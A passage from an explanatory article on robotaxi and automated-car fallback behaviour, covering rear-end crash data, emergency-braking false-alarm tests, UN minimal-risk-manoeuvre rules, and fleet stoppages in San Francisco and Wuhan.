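| Being hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower |

The two rear-end rows count only crashes between two vehicles. The reduction in being hit from behind is based on 13 crashes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65% lower to 3% higher than that of human drivers. The selection of crashes is subjective, though Teoh and colleagues kept doubtful cases in, which makes the comparison less favorable to Waymo.

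Waymo's cars were probably hit from behind less often per mile than human drivers' cars, even though being hit from behind by one other vehicle made up 20% of Waymo's crashes and only 11% of the human drivers' crashes. Waymo's share is larger because its rates of other types of crash were even further below the human rates. Rear-end crashes of all kinds, whichever vehicle did the hitting, made up almost the same share for both (30% and 31%).

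Waymo's cars don't seem to be hit from behind more often than human-driven cars, which is evidence against the view that robotaxis often brake hard needlessly and cause others to run into them. Sudden interventions could still cause a few rear-end crashes without raising the overall rate, if the car avoids many others by driving smoothly most of the time.

The figures also provide little information about the kind of Zoox crash that NHTSA investigated. Teoh and colleagues put any collision with a cyclist or motorcyclist into a separate category, even if the motorcycle hit the car from behind. They could compute rates only for Waymo, because other companies don't publish their driverless mileage.

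More recent crashes show the same pattern, with a larger share of impacts from behind. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 crashes of driverless Waymo cars between August 2025 and March 2026 in which someone was injured or an airbag went off. In 48 of them (62%), another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

| What the Waymo was doing when hit from behind | Crashes |
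|---|---|
| Standing at a stop sign or traffic light | 24 |
| Moving | 13 |
| Yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle | 6 |
| Stopped to pick up or drop off a passenger | 4 |
| Standing in a line of stopped cars | 1 |

A rear-end collision therefore does not prove that the car in front braked needlessly. A driver looking at a phone can hit a car that has been standing at a red light for ten seconds. Even hard braking just before the impact may be justified. A Zoox car waiting to turn left, for example, braked because an oncoming car accelerated abruptly, which may well have been the right response. The vehicle behind ran into it, and the safety driver reported an injury.

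A Waymo's full stop at a stop sign is a borderline case. The stop is lawful and safe for people crossing, but unpredictable in Dragan and Srinivasa's sense, because many human drivers roll through stop signs and a following driver who expects that may not stop in time.

The driver behind can be legally at fault even if the braking was unnecessary. Understanding AI found a couple of possible cases of phantom braking among the 78 crashes. In one, a Waymo stopped for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed. In another, a Waymo began to move, then stopped again and turned on its hazard lights, for reasons Waymo did not explain. In Phoenix, a Waymo braked and changed lanes after a dog ran into the road, and the vehicle behind hit the Waymo. The Waymo had a reason to brake, but it may still have braked suddenly enough to surprise the other driver.

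Teoh and colleagues judged that the automated car was, or may have been, the main cause of seven of the 53 rear-end crashes they kept from all companies. The automated car ran into the other vehicle in only three of the 53. So in at least four, another vehicle hit the automated car, but the automated car may have been mainly responsible, for instance because it stopped unexpectedly. Such crashes make up at most a few per cent of the 159, although the descriptions are short and partly redacted, so there could easily be others.

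Some harm never appears in such counts, because a car can cause a crash without being part of it. In one of Understanding AI's cases, the vehicle hit from behind was two places behind the Waymo. A driver who brakes in time for a robotaxi may still be hit by the car behind, and the robotaxi company may never learn of the crash.

### The US test for false activation

Nearly every new car has automatic emergency braking, which brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver hasn't reacted enough. It resembles a hard switch, except that it takes over from a human. A US safety standard for these systems, which includes a test for braking without cause, is one of the few rules that define a false alarm numerically.

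eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* sets out two tests, both at 80 km/h in daylight. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the sort that covers holes at roadworks, 2.4 metres wide, 3.7 metres long and 25 millimetres thick. Such plates can produce a strong radar reflection without being an obstacle. In the other, the car drives between two stationary dummy vehicles 4.5 metres apart. Testers repeat each test with and without pressing the brake pedal. The car fails if automatic braking adds 0.25 g or more, about 2.5 m/s², to the deceleration that the driver's own braking would produce.

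The limit makes sense for the driver behind. In the earlier example, with the cars 15 metres apart, if the front car braked at 2.45 m/s², the follower would have to brake at about 2.9 m/s². Like a graded intervention, the rule allows for gentle braking by mistake but not hard braking.

The two test scenes cover few of the things that can fool a car, though. The track must be dry and free of bridges and overhead signs, and testers may not drive towards a low sun. Many of Tesla's phantom-braking complaints involved shadows on the road. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article in a magazine for truck drivers, mentions lorries braking falsely for the shadow of an overpass or for guardrails in a bend. A car could pass both tests and still brake at every such shadow. A handful of passes also can't show whether a car makes rare errors, such as one false alarm per 100 hours of driving.

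The same standard pushes manufacturers towards earlier braking. The car must avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds of up to 80 km/h without the driver's help. If it brakes at 8 m/s² from that speed, it has to start 31 metres away, 1.4 seconds before it would hit the vehicle. A driver who swerves hard, accelerating sideways at 5 m/s², can move over by two metres in 0.9 seconds. The car therefore has to start braking about half a second before the driver would have to swerve, when the driver may still be about to steer around the obstacle. The braking would look like a false alarm to that driver and to anyone following.

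Carmakers have made a similar complaint. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* reports that the head of their trade group argues the standard, unless substantially changed, will make cars with emergency braking drive unpredictably and erratically. The group has a commercial interest in a weaker rule, and it sued to block the standard in January 2025. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that the court put the case on hold the following month. But NHTSA expected the standard to save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year.

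The automatic emergency braking standard applies to most cars built from 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed postponing this date to September 2031 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). Its administrator said the technology had not progressed as much as expected. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a road safety group that calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous to everyone on the road. NHTSA has not finalized the postponement and is also asking for comments on possible technical changes to the standard.

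## What the car does after the safety controller takes over

A robotaxi has no driver to decide what to do after an automatic stop, so its designers have to decide in advance how each takeover ends. Often the danger passes within seconds and the learned policy can resume driving. But if the scene stays unfamiliar or a computer has failed, the car needs an end state, a condition in which it can remain until someone solves the problem.

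The theory of the recoverable set is little help here. The rover in *Neural Simplex Architecture* is safe once it stops, because it can no longer run into anything. But a lorry can still hit a car that has stopped in a motorway lane.

### Four ways to end a takeover

| Response | What the car must still perceive | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Continue at lower speed | The road ahead, at shorter range | Faster traffic behind; driving further into an unrecognised hazard |
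| Pull over | Free space at the roadside, and traffic beside and behind | A collision while changing lanes or at the kerb |
| Stop in the lane | The lane ahead and any vehicle close behind | A collision from behind; blocked traffic |
| Ask a remote worker | Enough to wait safely, plus a working data link | A slow or wrong answer |

A car travelling at 5 m/s and braking at 3 m/s² stops within 4.2 metres, so a short-range sensor can protect it even if the cameras are dazzled. On a motorway, though, traffic at 30 m/s would approach it from behind at 25 m/s. Continuing slowly also doesn't help with a hazard the software doesn't recognise. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* mentions a Waymo recall after several of its cars drove into flooded streets.

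Stopping in the lane is the easiest response to build, since a safety controller that can only brake can do it. Whether it is safe depends on how far away other drivers can see the stopped car. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 4 m/s² needs 45 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 95 metres from 80 km/h, so a car stopped just beyond a bend may come into view too late, even with its hazard lights on.

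Pulling over clears the lane, but it requires much of what the learned policy does, including finding a gap and predicting what others will do. That is reasonable after a near-collision in which perception worked well. It tends to be hardest after a novelty alarm or a computer failure, which is also when a good end state matters most. After a novelty alarm, the car would be attempting a complicated manoeuvre with perception it has just classed as unreliable, and after a computer failure it may not be able to steer at all.

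A remote worker can recognise a scene that the software can't, but not quickly enough for a moving car, which covers 150 metres in ten seconds at 15 m/s. The car therefore usually has to stop and wait, often in its lane. The wait is harmless if it lasts a few seconds.

### The minimal risk manoeuvre in UN Regulation 157

When an automated car cannot continue, a minimal risk manoeuvre brings it to a stop in a place of acceptable risk, and engineers call the result a minimal risk condition. In January 2020, the British Standards Institution (BSI) defined this condition as a state in which the likelihood of a collision is minimised. By June, according to BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020), the definition had changed to a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. Under the newer definition, the car can drive on slowly during the manoeuvre but must stop to complete it.

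*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets requirements for automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h on roads with a physical barrier between opposing traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. A human must be available to take over, so the regulation doesn't cover robotaxis.

It treats danger and inability to continue separately. If avoiding a collision requires braking at 5 m/s² or more, the car performs an emergency manoeuvre, braking fully if necessary. The system keeps driving once the danger is over. If there is a severe failure or the driver doesn't respond, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, which normally follows this sequence.

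1. The system asks the driver to take over, with a visual signal and a sound or vibration.
2. Within four seconds the warning becomes more insistent and includes vibration, unless the car is standing still.
3. After ten seconds at the earliest, the manoeuvre begins and the hazard lights come on. In a severe failure it may begin at once.
4. The car slows to a standstill, aiming for no more than 4 m/s². It may brake harder very briefly, for instance to alert the driver, or in a severe failure.
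5. The system switches off. The hazard lights stay on, and the car doesn't move again without a human.

At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in the ten seconds of warning and another 163 metres while braking at 4 m/s². For over half a kilometre, the regulation relies on a system that has just signalled that it can't continue. That works if the reason is an approaching motorway exit or a driver who has fallen asleep, but less well if the system has lost track of the lane.

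The 4 m/s² limit is half of full braking, but the driver behind may have to brake harder than that. In the earlier example of two cars 15 metres apart at 54 km/h, that driver would have to brake at 5.5 m/s².

The car should stop wherever the risk is lowest, which may be the hard shoulder or its own lane. A system approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre. It normally waits three seconds before starting a lane change and replaces the hazard lights with the indicator while it does so.

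To change lanes, the car must be able to detect vehicles far behind it. Suppose the speed limit is 100 km/h and the slower lane looks empty. The car has to assume that a vehicle is approaching at 130 km/h from the edge of its rear sensors' range. It should not make that vehicle brake harder than 3.7 m/s², or let the gap between them fall below the distance the car travels in half a second. If the approaching driver starts braking 0.4 seconds into the lane change, the rear sensors must reach 43 metres when the car is doing 80 km/h and 100 metres when it has slowed to 40 km/h, so braking before looking for the hard shoulder makes the lane change harder.

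These figures come from the text that took effect in January 2023. A Council of the EU document lists further changes to Regulation 157 among the proposals for a UN vote in June 2026.

### The newer UN rules

At that June meeting, the UN's vehicle-standards forum also approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. One of the two parallel texts is a global technical regulation, which each country still has to bring into its own law, as NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains. The other is a UN regulation for approving vehicles, provisionally numbered 185. A United Nations notice (2026) dated 30 July gives member countries six months to object to it, so it was still a draft in December 2026.

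The new rules cover cars with and without a human who can take over. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by a security-software company, calls the end state a "mitigated risk condition", which the car must reach by itself if no human responds. The rules are much less specific than Regulation 157 about how the car reaches it. According to a proposed explanatory text summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, they state when the car must reach this condition but don't prescribe the route or the end state. Under this text, the car is expected to come to a full stop with the parking brake on, and possibly the hazard lights. Examples include stopping in the lane or on the shoulder, leaving the motorway, and driving to the nearest parking space.

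The 4 m/s² figure may be kept, since a May 2026 proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would add it to an annex of the global text as the deceleration for fallback. Amendments proposed in June also mention deceleration limits, but their summary gives no number.

SAE, an engineering standards organisation, found a gap in the draft's reporting duties. Manufacturers would have to report a car that fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs to. But according to another entry in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), they would not have to report one that reaches it in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with other traffic on the way. A car that stops in the middle lane of a ring road and applies its parking brake could then count as a success, and regulators would not receive reports of the cases they most need to see.

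According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, China's new national standard requires the car to stop in a safe area or at the roadside where possible, and in the lane only if a severe failure makes those options unsafe. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

### Cruise, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over and dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. She survived with serious injuries.

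According to Cruise's recall notice from November 2023, the car pulled over after a collision because its software had wrongly classified it as a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after side impacts to avoid blocking traffic. The company recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay put in a case like this.

Pulling over is often better than stopping in the lane, because a car that stays in its lane after a light bump on a fast road risks a second collision. Here, pulling over was the worst choice available because the car had no reliable information about the space beneath it. A pedestrian who was just in front of the bumper and has disappeared from the sensors may well be under the car, so an empty list of obstacles doesn't justify moving. After contact with a person, or with anything it can't identify, the car should stay where it is until a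 human has checked.

### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across San Francisco. At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing. Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (2025) report in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* that the cars stalled in junctions and blocked main roads, and that at least one city official complained that they had impeded emergency vehicles.

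According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. So many lights were out at once that requests arrived faster than they could be answered, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo then suspended the service, instructed the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

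Novelty is the closest match of the three kinds of trigger. Nothing in the cars had broken, and Waymo describes the requests as a precaution from its early deployment. The company doesn't say whether a novelty score, a fixed rule or something else prompts them.

A simple queue shows how quickly such a system can fail. If $N$ cars each drive for $T$ minutes between requests and then wait $W$ minutes for an answer, and the staff answer $X$ requests a minute, then

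$$
N = X\,(T + W).
$$

Suppose 20 workers serve a fleet of 800 cars and need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 40 requests a minute. On a normal day, when each car sends one request every two hours, they receive fewer than seven a minute. If a power cut makes each car send a request after every 12 minutes of driving, the staff can't keep up, and the wait $W$ rises to 8 minutes. At any moment, 320 of the 800 cars are standing still. If each car sent a request only once every 24 minutes, the staff would get about 33 a minute and almost nobody would wait.

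Near the limit, a modest rise in how often cars ask for help is therefore enough to turn a smooth service into one with hundreds of blocked junctions. Waymo is trying to reduce these requests by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check from some crossings. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the workers' answers changed what the car did, which Waymo has not published.

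### Wuhan, March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on the roads of Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global (2026). The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) describes some cars standing in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides. Gioino (2026) reports that passengers were trapped for up to two hours.

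AP reports that one passenger's car stopped just after turning a corner. The screen displayed a message that the car had malfunctioned and staff would arrive within five minutes. When nobody came, the passenger pressed the SOS button, was told that staff were on their way, and eventually opened the door and got out. Getting out may be sensible on a quiet street, but on an elevated ring road the passenger has to choose between sitting in a stationary car and walking through fast traffic.

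The police blamed the stops on a "system failure" and reported no injuries. Reuters wrote on 1 April that the cause was still under investigation. Because so many cars stopped on one evening, the most likely cause is something they shared, such as a central server or a software update, though the police did not name one.

Regulation 157 would accept a stop in the lane if a failed car could do nothing better, but what a failed car can do depends on its design. If the minimal risk manoeuvre runs on the same computer or needs the same server as ordinary driving, one fault disables both. A car with a small independent computer that had its own sensors and a stored map of the hard shoulder could have left the ring road.

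### When a whole fleet falls back together

In San Francisco and Wuhan, one event stopped many cars. Safety targets are usually set per car, such as one fallback per 100 hours of driving. Suppose each of 500 cars meets that target and stops for ten minutes after each fallback. If the fallbacks are independent, fewer than one car is stopped on average, and the chance that ten or more are stopped at any given moment is about 1 in 50 million.

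If one event a year also stopped every car, a car that drives 5,000 hours a year would have 51 fallbacks instead of 50. An engineer watching the rate per car would see a 2% increase, which could easily be noise, but 500 cars would be stopped in the city's roads at once.

Cars in the same fleet run the same software with the same novelty threshold, so a scene that is unfamiliar to one is unfamiliar to all. A threshold carefully calibrated to allow one false alarm in 200 trips can meet that limit even if most of the false alarms happen on the same evening. Mobileye's argument about independent failures concerns components within one car, so it doesn't cover false alarms shared across a fleet.

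Giving each car a slightly different threshold would spread out the fallbacks only if the event's score fell within the range of those thresholds. If the thresholds range from 0.06 to 0.08 and a city-wide blackout scores 0.2, every car still falls back.

Treating simultaneous requests as a sign of a shared cause would help more. If 50 cars request help with dark traffic lights within ten minutes, one worker could recognise the power cut and answer for all of them. Waymo's update does something similar by sending information about outages to the whole fleet. A wrong answer would also reach every car at once, so someone should test it on a few cars first.

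Where a car stops also matters more when it is part of a fleet. One car stopped in its lane is a nuisance, but several hundred can block the roads that recovery crews need to reach them. Pulling over avoids this if there is enough room at the kerb.

### How dangerous a stopped car is

The best official evidence on stopped robotaxis is fairly reassuring. In the same investigation that counted Cruise's hard-braking events, NHTSA also examined cases in which Cruise cars had become immobilised, and collected information from five other operators. None of the immobilisations it reviewed had led to a crash or an injury. The agency concluded that the risk depends heavily on where the car stands and on whether its hazard lights come on automatically so that others can see it. (The dragging is no exception to this finding, since the woman was injured because the car moved.)

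NHTSA's summary doesn't give the number of immobilisations, so the absence of crashes is hard to interpret. If there were 100 immobilisations, a true crash rate of up to about 3% would be compatible with no crashes. If there were 1,000, the limit would be about 0.3%. At 3%, a hundred cars stopping together would cause three crashes on average.

The police in Wuhan reported no injuries either, although The Next Web mentions a video that appeared to show the stopped cars causing a collision. Neither finding includes harm caused by delay. If a stationary robotaxi holds up an ambulance for four minutes, any resulting harm to the patient does not appear in crash records.

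Given NHTSA's emphasis on location, a car that can still steer and sense the road a few metres ahead need not stop at the first opportunity. At 5 m/s, it can travel 200 metres in 40 seconds with its hazard lights on, which may be enough to get past a bend, clear a junction or reach a wider stretch of road.
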